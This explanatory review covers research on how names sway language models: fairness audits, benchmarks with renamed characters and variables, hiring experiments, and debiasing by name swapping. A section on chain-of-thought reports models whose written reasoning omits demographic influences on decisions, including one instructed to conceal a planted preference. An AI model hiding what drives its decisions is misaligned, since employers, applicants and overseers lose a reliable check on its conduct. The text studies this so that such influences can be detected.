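Like any name swap, replaying a message under a different name changes only the name, so it can't detect worse answers to a writing style that is more common in one group. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines a related source of bias, conversation topics. Replaying only the first message also misses effects that build up over a long exchange.

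*Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's public summary of the study, states that the research mainly covers text conversations in English, common American names and two genders. The study therefore provides little evidence about how ChatGPT answers users with names that are less common in the United States, such as Min-jun.

### Assumptions about a user's culture

A chatbot may also answer as if users belong to the culture their names come from. Pawar, Arora and colleagues examine this in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025).

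A simple way to measure such an assumption is to compare replies with and without the name:

presumption = share of replies that draw on the culture when the user has a name from it − share that do so when the user gives no name

If 40% of replies to a user named Min-jun include a Korean dish, compared with 10% of replies when no name is given, the measured presumption is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the no-name rate is necessary because a model may recommend Korean food to everyone.

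Some names are better evidence than others. Maria could come from Portugal, Poland or the Philippines, whereas Min-jun is almost always a Korean name.

Such assumptions could be common despite OpenAI's low rates, because its main score covers all kinds of real requests, including many that leave no room for an assumption, and counts a difference only if the judge considers it harmful. Giving Min-jun a Korean recipe would raise the presumption in the formula above, but would probably not count as a harmful stereotype.

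### Helpful adaptation or stereotyping?

One argument for adapting answers to a user's name is that people leave out most of what a good adviser would want to know. A friend suggesting dinner for Min-jun might well think of Korean food, and a chatbot that ignores the name may default to American dishes, which also assumes a culture. Eloundou and colleagues regard some of the differences they found as neutral or even arguably helpful.

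On the other side, the chatbot has only Min-jun's name to go on, unlike a friend who knows him. If he grew up in Ohio and wants a recipe for chilli, the chatbot treats him as a foreigner by guessing that he wants Korean food. It may make the same mistake every time he asks for a gift, a film or a holiday destination, and he can't see what it would have suggested to Greg. He could also have mentioned Korean food if he had wanted it.

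Which reading is right for a given request depends partly on what users want. Let q be the share of users with a certain name who would welcome the adapted answer, b how much they gain from it, and c how much it costs the others. Adapting does more good than harm if:

q × b > (1 − q) × c

If a right guess does twice as much good as a wrong guess does harm, adapting is worthwhile when more than a third of these users welcome it. If a wrong guess is insulting and does three times as much harm as a right one does good, more than three quarters would have to welcome it. The benefit and harm will differ between requests, since an unwanted recipe is a smaller nuisance than career advice based on a stereotype.

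OpenAI's study did not measure q, b or c. Its raters judged whether a difference would be harmful in general, not what they would want for themselves. Perhaps the closest evidence is Lucy and colleagues' survey about suggested email replies, in which a large minority objected to any guess about gender. But people may feel differently about a guess that affects a recipe than about one that affects a pronoun.

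A suitable experiment would recruit people with the names in question and have them make their own requests. Each would see one reply written with their real name and one written without it, in random order, and say which was more useful and by how much. The researchers would then reveal which reply had used the name and ask again, because someone may like a suggestion until they learn why they got it. They should report the distribution of opinions as well as the average. If 60% slightly prefer the adapted reply and 40% find it offensive, a majority vote would favour a practice that does more harm than good.

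The experiment should also include a reply that asks whether the user wants a particular cuisine. The question takes every user a moment to answer, but it avoids a wrong guess about what Min-jun wants and also works for a user named Greg who wants Korean food.

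## Do names change answers in mathematics, logic and programming?

Mathematics, logic and programming are the cleanest fields for testing name swaps, because the correct answer is known and can't depend on the name. Renaming Roger in a word problem doesn't change how many balls he has, whereas nobody can say whether Min-jun would like a Korean recipe without knowing his tastes. Names still cause mistakes. In school mathematics they now seem to reduce good models' accuracy only slightly, but misleading names in programs lowered some older models' accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points.

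### Accuracy and flips

Many tests in these fields report only how far a model's accuracy falls. Let b be the share of problems that a model solves only with the original name, and f the share that it solves only with the new name. Then:

change in accuracy = f − b

share of problems whose result changes = b + f

Suppose that after a name swap, a model fails 12 of 100 problems it had solved and solves 11 it had failed. Its accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, although 23 results have changed. The change in accuracy is like the signed gap, and the number of changed results is like the flip rate. The flip rate can be higher than b + f, though, because it also counts cases in which one wrong answer replaces another. Some of the 23 results might have changed without a swap, so the noise floor matters here too.

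### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Because models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) created new versions in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. The researchers took such variation as a sign that models match patterns from their training text instead of reasoning.

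However, any score on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model solves each problem with the same probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is:

SD = √[p(1 − p) / 100]

The table compares this figure with the standard deviation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found across the 50 sets:

| Model | Average accuracy | Actual SD | SD from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |
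| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |

For all 25 models, the actual spread was smaller than the formula predicts, because problems differ in difficulty. A model that always solves 70 of the problems, never solves 10 and solves each of the other 20 half the time also averages 80%, but its score has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points instead of 4. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov conclude in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the variation is unsurprising.

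Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that chance is the wrong comparison, because someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it when only the names change, so the results shouldn't vary at all. They have a point. Nearly all the models ran at temperature zero, where repeating an identical problem would usually have produced the same answer, so the new wording must have caused most of the variation. But the variation is no larger than one would expect from a model that sometimes makes mistakes on problems that are hard for it. It is therefore evidence that wording matters, but only weak evidence about whether the model reasons.

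The 50 sets also changed names and numbers together. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names (of people, places, foods and currencies), scores varied less, and accuracy on the original problems was much closer to the middle of the range. New numbers had a larger effect than new names.

Most models did somewhat worse on the new problems than on the originals. For example, Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% to 79.1%. But the original score rests on only 100 problems. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant decline in three of the 25 models and a significant improvement in one. They also noticed that the new numbers could be larger. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have 100 to 500. They estimated that even if Phi-3.5-mini always set up the calculation correctly, it would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers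 and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed this by retesting 20 of the models with an analysis that accounted for the dependence between the 50 versions of each problem. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, but for four of them the change was no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. For five of the eight, the change was not significant with any of four other prompt formats. Little of the decline that made GSM-Symbolic famous can therefore be due to names.

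The paper's most striking result, a fall in accuracy of up to 65 points, came from adding irrelevant remarks to the problems, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. This result has nothing to do with names either. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found a similar fall in newer models with its own set of remarks, but the fall nearly disappeared when the test kept only clearly irrelevant remarks.

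### Celebrities and Linda

Names had a more consistent effect in a test of logic from the same year. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often violate this rule when B fits what they know about someone, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

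Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave nine models 100 such problems about celebrities. In one, the model must decide whether it is more likely that the first show of Taylor Swift's tour will flop, or that it will flop but she will eventually sell over a million tickets for the tour. The first option is more likely whoever the performer is, but what a model has learned about Swift makes the second sound plausible. The researchers then replaced the celebrity's name with an ordinary one, such as Lauren.

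When the prompt contained just the question, GPT-4o solved 19 problems only with the ordinary name and 3 only with the celebrity's. When the prompt also contained three worked examples, swapping the names changed none of its results. Across nine models and six kinds of prompt, the ordinary name led to more correct answers in 47 of 54 combinations. The paper describes the effect as significant in every test, but its table marks only 19 of the 54 combinations as significant. The researchers didn't measure a noise floor, but the consistent direction of the effect is good evidence that famous names mislead models.

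In a second test, the researchers made the swap in a worked example that preceded the question, replacing the Linda problem with a version about someone called Bob. They then compared the models' answers to 500 other problems. Llama 3 70B solved 253 of them only after the Linda example and 18 only after the Bob example, so its accuracy fell by 47 points. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall when it answered directly (14 solved only after Linda, 18 only after Bob), but it did fall when the model reasoned step by step (64 and 22).

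A likely explanation is that Linda's name appears in many texts that explain the fallacy, so the name cues the solution. However, the paper describes the Bob version as a rephrasing, so other words may have changed along with the name. In either case, a test of whether a model understands the conjunction rule should not use Linda's name.

### Inside three small models

Changing ordinary names can also change a model's answers. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, replaced the characters' names in 341 GSM8K problems with randomly chosen ones and kept the numbers the same. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After the swap, Mistral-7B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 27.3% of the 341 problems, Llama-3-8B on 23.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 18.2%. The percentages are higher if we count only the problems each model had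 originally solved.

The researchers counted only changes from right to wrong (b in the formulas above). They don't report f, so accuracy may have fallen by much less than these figures. They ran each version only once, at temperature zero, so they didn't measure the remaining noise.

Their results for number formats are a reason for some caution. When they wrote "5 dollars" instead of "$5", or made similar changes, Mistral went from right to wrong on 63.1% of 336 problems, so it must have solved at least that share of the originals. On the full GSM8K test, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 39.7% for the preceding version of this model and 56.2% for the following one. The choice of problems or the prompt might explain the difference, but so might the way the researchers extracted the answers.

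Han and colleagues then examined what happens inside the models when an answer flips. They used two main methods:

1. Comparing layers. They converted the activations after each layer into probabilities for the next token, for both versions of a problem. They then looked for the first layer at which the most probable token differed.
2. Replacing activations, known as activation patching. They ran the changed problem again, but at one layer they replaced the activations of the differing tokens with those from the original problem. If the correct answer returned, the information needed to restore it was present at that point.

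The two versions of a problem diverged earlier when the answer flipped. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, they diverged on average at layer 9.1 for flipped problems and layer 11.6 for the others. But the difference predicts individual flips poorly. Given one flipped and one stable problem, choosing the one that diverged earlier would identify the flipped one only 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model.

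The table shows how often patching restored the correct answer in 60 flipped problems per model, and how many flips the researchers could repair with their best method. All these figures combine name swaps with changes of number format.

| Model | Restored by patching | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 (72%) | 27 of 222 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 (5%) | 16 of 305 (5%) |

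As a repair, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for original and changed problems, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model ran. Retraining a few layers worked about as well.

Patching worked far better than repair in Llama because it copies the activations from the original version of the same problem, which the model had already solved. A practical repair has to work without that version and apply the same correction to every problem. If replacing Roger with Jamal shifts the activations in one direction and writing out "dollars" shifts them in another, a correction based on the average shift fits neither change. In Mistral and Qwen, even patching rarely helped. Han and colleagues think the disturbance spreads along several routes in these models, so blocking one isn't enough.

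Switching off part of a single layer restored the correct answer in 29 of Qwen's 60 problems, although patching had restored none. Another possible explanation is that many of these answers are so unstable that almost any disturbance can change them. To test this, the researchers could apply the same disturbances to problems that the model had solved under both names and count how many it then got wrong.

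### Newer models

Larger and newer models make far fewer such mistakes on school problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals. It solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the versions with new names and numbers. Eighteen answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, so only 2.3% of the results changed.

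If losses and gains were equally likely, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur about 1% of the time. The evidence for a real decline is weaker than this suggests, because the 1,000 problems come from only 100 templates, and a single awkward template can account for several losses. It's also unclear how much of the decline is due to names, since the numbers changed too. Having the model write a program to calculate the answer didn't help, as it then lost 31 problems and gained 14.

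*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested the effects of changing names and numbers separately in several languages, with models that included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Changing the names of people and things affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Larger changes to the setting may still affect accuracy. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) adapted problems to six cultures that are underrepresented in such tests, and found that 14 models did worse in unfamiliar settings even though the numbers and logic stayed the same. Adapting a problem this way can change much more than the main character's name, so the result can't be attributed to names alone.

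### Renamed variables in competition problems

Variable names provide an even cleaner test than people's names, because they have no meaning beyond the problem. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. They used descriptive names, unrelated words, misleading names and random letters. In the misleading version of one problem, for example, the V in V = (5/3)πr²h, the formula for the volume of a buoy, is called "surfacearea".

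They tested 18 models, and accuracy changed little. Descriptive names made practically no difference, and even for the kind of renaming that did the most damage, the median decline was 2.1 points. Changing the mathematics while keeping the idea of the proof cost 10.3 points. Yet the researchers also calculated what share of the problems a model had originally solved it then failed:

loss rate = b / (b + s)

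Here s is the share of problems that the model solves in both versions. The median loss rate after renaming was 40%.

The two results are compatible only if the models also solved many problems they had previously failed. For example, if a model solves half of the original problems but then no longer solves 40% of those, its accuracy falls by 20 points. For the overall decline to be only about 2 points, it must also solve roughly 36% of the problems it had previously failed.

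Random variation can produce this pattern. A model that had a 50% chance of solving each problem would fail half of the problems it had solved in a second run with the same names, and its average would stay the same. Hao and colleagues ran each version once, so their 40% includes an unknown amount of such noise. Another of their experiments shows that this noise isn't negligible. They took renamed problems that four models had failed after solving the original, and let the models try again, with and without the beginning of an expert's solution. In 90 cases, the models succeeded with this help but failed without it. But in 28 cases, only the attempt without help succeeded, although the prompt contained only the same renamed problem.

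Hao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Golikov and others, who made 13 kinds of change to the text of problems from another competition, the AIME, and found the leading models largely resilient. This result and the small changes in average accuracy suggest that superficial features such as names are no longer a major obstacle for strong models in mathematics. Researchers would have to run each version several times to find out whether such features still affect individual answers.

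### Renaming that leaves a program unchanged

Programmers can rename a variable without changing what a program does, as long as they follow two rules. They must replace the name everywhere it refers to that variable, and the new name must not clash with one already in use. Here is a five-line Python function with misleading names:

```
def find_minimum(prices):
    lowest = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
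        if price > lowest: lowest = price
    return lowest
```

Given the prices 3, 8 and 5, the function returns 8. It starts with the first price and replaces it whenever it finds a higher one, so it returns the maximum. Renaming the function `find_maximum` and the variable `highest` would make the code easier to understand, but the function would still return 8. Renaming `lowest` to `price` would break the second rule. The loop would then overwrite the stored value each time, and the function would return the last price, 5.

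Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used such renaming to test how far models rely on names when they interpret code. They left the names of outside functions alone, since changing those could change what a program does. In one test, a model saw a function and two descriptions, and had to choose the one that matched. The function had its original names, neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or names taken from an unrelated program. In the last case, the wrong description was that of the unrelated program. The models chose correctly this often:

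| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

With misleading names, GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than guessing. The other three models did as well or nearly as well with placeholders as with meaningful names, so they could work out what the code did without help from the names. But when the names were misleading, they followed the names instead of the code in about a quarter of cases.

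Placeholders reduced accuracy more when the models had to judge whether a single description fitted the code. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.3% with the original names to 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with misleading names. In nearly all of the additional errors, it rejected a correct description. Choosing between two descriptions is easier, because a model only has to find the better match.

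The models also had to complete unfinished functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 succeeded in 86.2% of cases with the original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with misleading names. As with the Putnam problems, the slight improvement with placeholders could be the net result of some new failures and more new successes.

Names mattered much less when a few lines of code determined the answer. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type (whether they hold a number, a list or something else) was clear from the surrounding code. Giving the variable a placeholder or a misleading name changed three models' accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was significant. However, the researchers changed only one name per program in this test, so there was less to mislead the models than in the other tests.

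All the models in the main tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how large the effect is in the systems programmers use today.

### Is it wrong to trust a programmer's names?

Programmers choose names to explain what their code is for, so a model is arguably right to use them. Shen and colleagues agree that good names are useful and don't want models to ignore them. They also point out that misleading cues in code can give human programmers a false first impression. But they criticize models for giving names too much weight when the code contradicts them.

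How much weight is too much depends on the question. As with the function `average` earlier, the name is irrelevant to what `find_minimum` returns but is evidence of what the programmer wanted. That evidence can be strong. Suppose programmers are equally likely to want the lowest or the highest price, type the wrong comparison sign 1% of the time and choose the opposite name 0.1% of the time. The function above then has two possible origins, a correct name with a wrong sign or a wrong name with a correct sign. The ratio of their probabilities is:

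(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The programmer is therefore about ten times as likely to have wanted the lowest price and made a mistake in the code. A model that suggests changing `>` to `<` makes good use of the name.

This defence works best for the unfinished functions. The researchers withheld the task descriptions, so the name was one of the few clues to what the missing part should do, and following a misleading name wasn't necessarily unreasonable. The defence is much weaker for the choice between two descriptions, where the code was complete and the names came from an unrelated program. If a function sorts a list, giving its variables names from a date-reading program doesn't make it a failed attempt to read a date.

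Relying on names is also risky in ordinary work such as program analysis. Software that reconstructs a program from its compiled form often can't recover the original names, and the author of a malicious program can choose harmless-sounding ones. A security reviewer who trusts a function called `check_password` may miss that it also sends the password to someone else.

A good answer about the five-line function would state that it returns the highest price and add that its name suggests the programmer wanted the lowest. A test that asked what the function returns and what the programmer intended, and scored the two answers separately, could distinguish a model that has misread the code from one that has understood it and is guessing at the programmer's intention.

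## Does a model's stated reasoning show the influence of a name?

Anyone can check a model's description of `find_minimum` by running the function, but a rejected applicant has no similar check. However, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought, and an employer can read it.

A model's stated reasoning may not show the influence of a name, because the model does not have to write down everything that affects its decision. Its answer can depend on the stated reasoning, and in a long calculation it may need the intermediate steps to reach the right result, but judging a résumé takes no long calculation. If the reasoning always mentioned the name, or the applicant's race or gender, when the name affected a decision, an employer could search the reasoning for bias instead of testing every résumé under two names.

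### One résumé, two justifications

Karvonen and Marks gave Claude 4 Sonnet the résumé of an IT specialist with an engineering degree and about 20 years' experience, mostly in the military and government. The prompt explained that the company could interview only 20 of more than 200 applicants. The applicant was either Tamika Williams or Todd Baker, and only the name, email address and pronouns differed. The model accepted her and rejected him:

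| Fact in both résumés | Reasoning about Tamika Williams | Reasoning about Todd Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Government and military career | A concern, but her core IT skills are transferable | May not suit a technology company, and counts against him |
| Format of the résumé | Could be more polished, but she deserves an interview anyway | Outdated, and one of the reasons to reject him |
| Technical background | Strong fundamentals, though perhaps too traditional | Solid, but no explicit mention of modern technology |

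Each justification is plausible. A recruiter who read only Todd Baker's rejection would have no reason to suspect that his name mattered. Only comparing the justifications shows that the model weighed the same facts differently.

Claude chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. Some of these decisions probably changed by chance, in which case the reasoning omitted nothing, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning behind biased decisions by three other commercial models.

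*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example by asking the same question many times. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

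### A search for unmentioned influences

A researcher who looks only for race and gender will miss other influences. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore automated the search. They tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 fictional loan applications and 1,500 fictional university applications. The method works as follows:

1. **Propose factors.** The researchers sort the applications into 10 groups of similar texts and give three from each to OpenAI's o3. It suggests factors that might sway a biased judge, such as the ethnicity a name suggests or the tone of the writing. It doesn't see the tested models' decisions.
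2. **Write pairs.** GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens it. For gender, it might change Neil to Neila or "he" to "she".
3. **Remove flawed factors.** GPT-5.2 checks samples of the pairs for other differences that could affect the decision. This removed 235 of 556 factors. Résumé length failed, for example, because the shorter versions also left out achievements.
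4. **Compare decisions.** The tested model reasons about each version and accepts or rejects it. McNemar's test then checks whether the changed decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain.
5. **Look for mentions.** GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. The method drops the factor if the model cited it in more than 30% of cases. It also drops factors that the model often cites when judging the original applications.

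The size of an effect is a net difference, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each of 1,290 university applications in a female and a male version, and favoured women by 4.3 percentage points. This means it accepted only the female version about 55 more times than it accepted only the male version. Its reasoning cited gender in 10.9% of the cases where the decision changed, which was low enough for the method to count gender as unmentioned.

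The researchers correct for multiple comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance level by the number of factors tested. For GPT-4.1's hiring decisions, 76 factors remained after the check of the original applications, so each needed a p-value below 0.05 / 76, or about 0.0007. To save money, the researchers start with 200 pairs and add more in stages. They drop a factor early if it is very unlikely to reach significance, and accept one early only on much stronger evidence. In this example, a factor would need a p-value below about 0.0000015 to be accepted halfway through the data.

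To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and either conceal this or state it openly. The method flagged 34 of the 40 concealed preferences and none of the 40 open ones. But the planted preferences were strong, so the test doesn't show how often the method finds weak ones.

### Results for hiring, loans and admissions

The table shows by how many percentage points each model favoured women over men, and Black or other minority applicants over white or majority ones, usually without mentioning gender or race. Ranges cover several ways of signalling the same group. A dash means the method reported no unmentioned effect, often because the model had mentioned gender or race.

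| Model | Hiring: women | Hiring: Black applicants | Loans: women | Loans: minorities | Admissions: women | Admissions: minorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – | – | 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.7–2.8 | – | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 | – | 2.6–2.7 | 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | 2.1 | – | – | – |
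| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | 6.0 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – | 3.7–6.0 | – | 4.6 |

Most effects are between about 2 and 5 points, and all favour women or minorities. Some versions changed only the first name, but others changed pronouns, stated the applicant's ethnicity or added membership of a historically Black fraternity, so not all of the effects are due to names.

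The paper reports 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero for only 35 of the 52 effects it found, although every effect had passed a much stricter test. The intervals are wider than necessary because the formula treats paired applicants as two separate groups. A more serious limitation is that ordinary details can have effects of the same size. When the researchers repeated part of the hiring test with Gemma 3 12B, signalling that an applicant was Black raised the interview rate by 2.0 to 2.3 points. Willingness to relocate raised it by 2.2 to 3.1 points, and a more professional email address raised it by 1.2 to 2.7. An employer may reasonably consider where someone is willing to work, so not every unmentioned influence is unfair.

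A model's written reasoning reveals many strong influences. Moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the city of the job raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the model's reasoning mentioned location whenever the decision changed. Searching the reasoning can therefore help an employer find some of the factors a model uses, but race or gender may still affect a decision when the reasoning doesn't mention them.

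### Mentioning a factor and admitting its influence

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models. When it judged the original university applications, its reasoning referred to applicants' minority status in 67.5% of cases, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude. In one case, it inferred from the name Shanice that the applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, and counted this in her favour. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

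Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that Grok has the same underlying bias in admissions but states it more openly in its reasoning. Their method can't confirm this for minority status, because it dropped that factor before measuring its effect on Grok's decisions. If a model favoured an applicant because of a name but wrote that the name was irrelevant, the method would count the denial as a mention and drop the factor, so the false denial would go undetected. Even if a model's reasoning mentions names, an employer still has to swap them to find out whether they affect its decisions.

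Extra training in reasoning doesn't seem to make models more likely to mention such influences. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same base model, but only QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In loan decisions, each had three unmentioned influences and mentioned about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Chua and Evans, in which reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints, such as a professor's supposed answer, 59% of the time and other models 7%. A model can easily refer to a hint because it is a separate statement, whereas a name may have many small effects on how the model reads a résumé.

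### Why might the reasoning omit the name?

If a name affects a decision and the reasoning doesn't mention it, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **The model does not represent the influence.** The name makes some sentences more probable, but nothing in the model's activations represents the fact that it is affecting the decision.
- **The model represents the influence without stating it.** Its activations contain the information that the applicant's group counts for or against her, but the reasoning leaves this out.
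- **The model makes up its reasons afterwards.** The name has largely settled the answer before the reasoning begins, and the reasoning only defends it.

Comparing decisions and reading the reasoning can't separate these three explanations, because they can all produce the same text. For example, Gemma's instructions included a planted loan preference and told the model to hide it, yet the method reported this preference in the same way as the other unmentioned influences.

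Interrupting a model's reasoning can test whether the answer was already settled. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts with Qwen3-8B. They chose eight prompts on which the model often changed its answer and generated 500 chains of reasoning for each combination of résumé and type of name. They then had the model regenerate the reasoning from each sentence onwards to measure how that sentence changed the probability of an interview. Sentences describing an applicant as overqualified, for example, lowered the probability.

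A name can influence the decision through such sentences even if they never mention it. Suppose the model calls white men overqualified in 30% of cases and Black women with the same résumé in 20%, and that being called overqualified lowers a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points. The difference in how often the sentence appears then contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 points to the gap in interview rates. In a statistical analysis of all the sentences, Macar and colleagues attributed an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men to differences in which sentences appeared.

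The researchers conclude that a name slightly shifts the reasoning, which then affects the decision. This is evidence against the idea that the model always settles on its answer before reasoning, but it doesn't rule it out, because an early preference for one answer could itself make certain sentences more likely. The analysis was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The researchers also deliberately chose cases in which the model was undecided, and it may settle on an answer earlier in clearer cases.

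Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it represents an influence it doesn't state. Karvonen and Marks found tentative signs of race and gender in later layers while models wrote neutral-sounding reasoning, but cautioned that they had studied few models and could have picked out patterns by chance. Editing the directions for race and gender provided stronger evidence. It reduced the gaps in interview decisions, so information about the applicant's group was present and affected the outcome. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also reports that models' internal estimates of people's expertise differed by race and gender, and that these differences were less visible in the models' answers.

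The experiments provide good evidence that the models represent that Tamika Williams is a Black woman, but little evidence that they represent that this improves her chances. The experiments therefore don't show that the models knowingly conceal a bias.

### Does reasoning first reduce the bias?

In Karvonen and Marks's tests, reasoning removed the hiring gaps in three commercial models, but the gaps returned when the prompt also called for strict selection. Other studies have found different results, partly because they measure different things.

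Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three models with and without reasoning. The models predicted people's income, reoffending or credit card default from short profiles that differed only in stated sex or race. The table counts pairs of profiles by whether the two predictions agreed:

| | Same prediction with reasoning | Different predictions with reasoning |
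|---|---|---|
| **Same prediction without reasoning** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| **Different predictions without reasoning** | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning raised the flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%, but the gap between groups grew in four of the nine combinations of model and task, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one. Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates more bias than it removes. They ran the models at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain the extra flips. But changing an irrelevant word might cause similar flips, so some of them may have nothing to do with sex or race.

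Short explanations don't reliably help either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models assess résumés that had no names but listed languages and hobbies suggesting the applicant's ethnicity and gender. When the models had to write a two- or three-sentence explanation before choosing between candidates, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall pattern. Longer reasoning may not help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave models up to 8,192 tokens to reason and found no reliable decrease in cognitive biases such as anchoring, though it did not test names.

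*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning weakened stereotyped associations in some model families but left non-social associations unchanged. The paper suggests that reasoning may bring out values that post-training emphasised, or suppress a stereotyped first response. Either effect could also reduce bias in a model's decisions, but weaker associations don't guarantee fairer decisions.

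A better test would give a model the same résumés under many names, with and without reasoning, using repeated runs and swaps between names from the same group as controls. It should also compare the gaps between groups in log odds, in case reasoning changes how many applicants the model accepts.

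## Can training make a model ignore names?

Reasoning before answering does not reliably make a model's decisions fairer, so researchers have also tried to train models not to depend on names. They have changed the text a model learns from, penalised the model when irrelevant details change its output, and built networks in which the names of symbols cannot matter. Most of this work used other irrelevant cues, such as a user's opinion or a word for a group, and only a small part used people's names.

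### Early methods

Three ideas from 2018 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers developed them for simpler software than today's chatbots.

The first idea was to balance the training text. In 2018, Lu and colleagues swapped gendered words such as "man" and "woman" in a copy of the text, then trained on both versions. To avoid errors such as calling Elizabeth a king, an improved version left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this could make the bias worse. A passage about Tom, in which "he" is a powerful executive, would appear unchanged in both versions, strengthening the link between "he" and "executive". They therefore swapped first names too.

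In the earlier example, "nurse" followed Jennifer's name in 60 of 1,000 sentences and Michael's in 10 of 1,000. Adding a copy of the text with the names swapped gives each name 2,000 sentences, 70 of which continue with "nurse", so a model would learn a probability of 3.5% for both. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also proposed swapping names in a random half of the documents, which gives the same 3.5% on average without duplicating any text.

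The choice of pairs matters. Suppose James occurs in 10,000 documents and Sybil in 100. If the two are swapped in half of the documents, Sybil will occur in about 5,000 that were about James and only 50 that were about Sybil, so it will in effect become a man's name. Pairing John with Taylor, which both men and women use, would often replace one man's name with another. The researchers therefore took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from American records and matched them by frequency and by how strongly each indicates gender.

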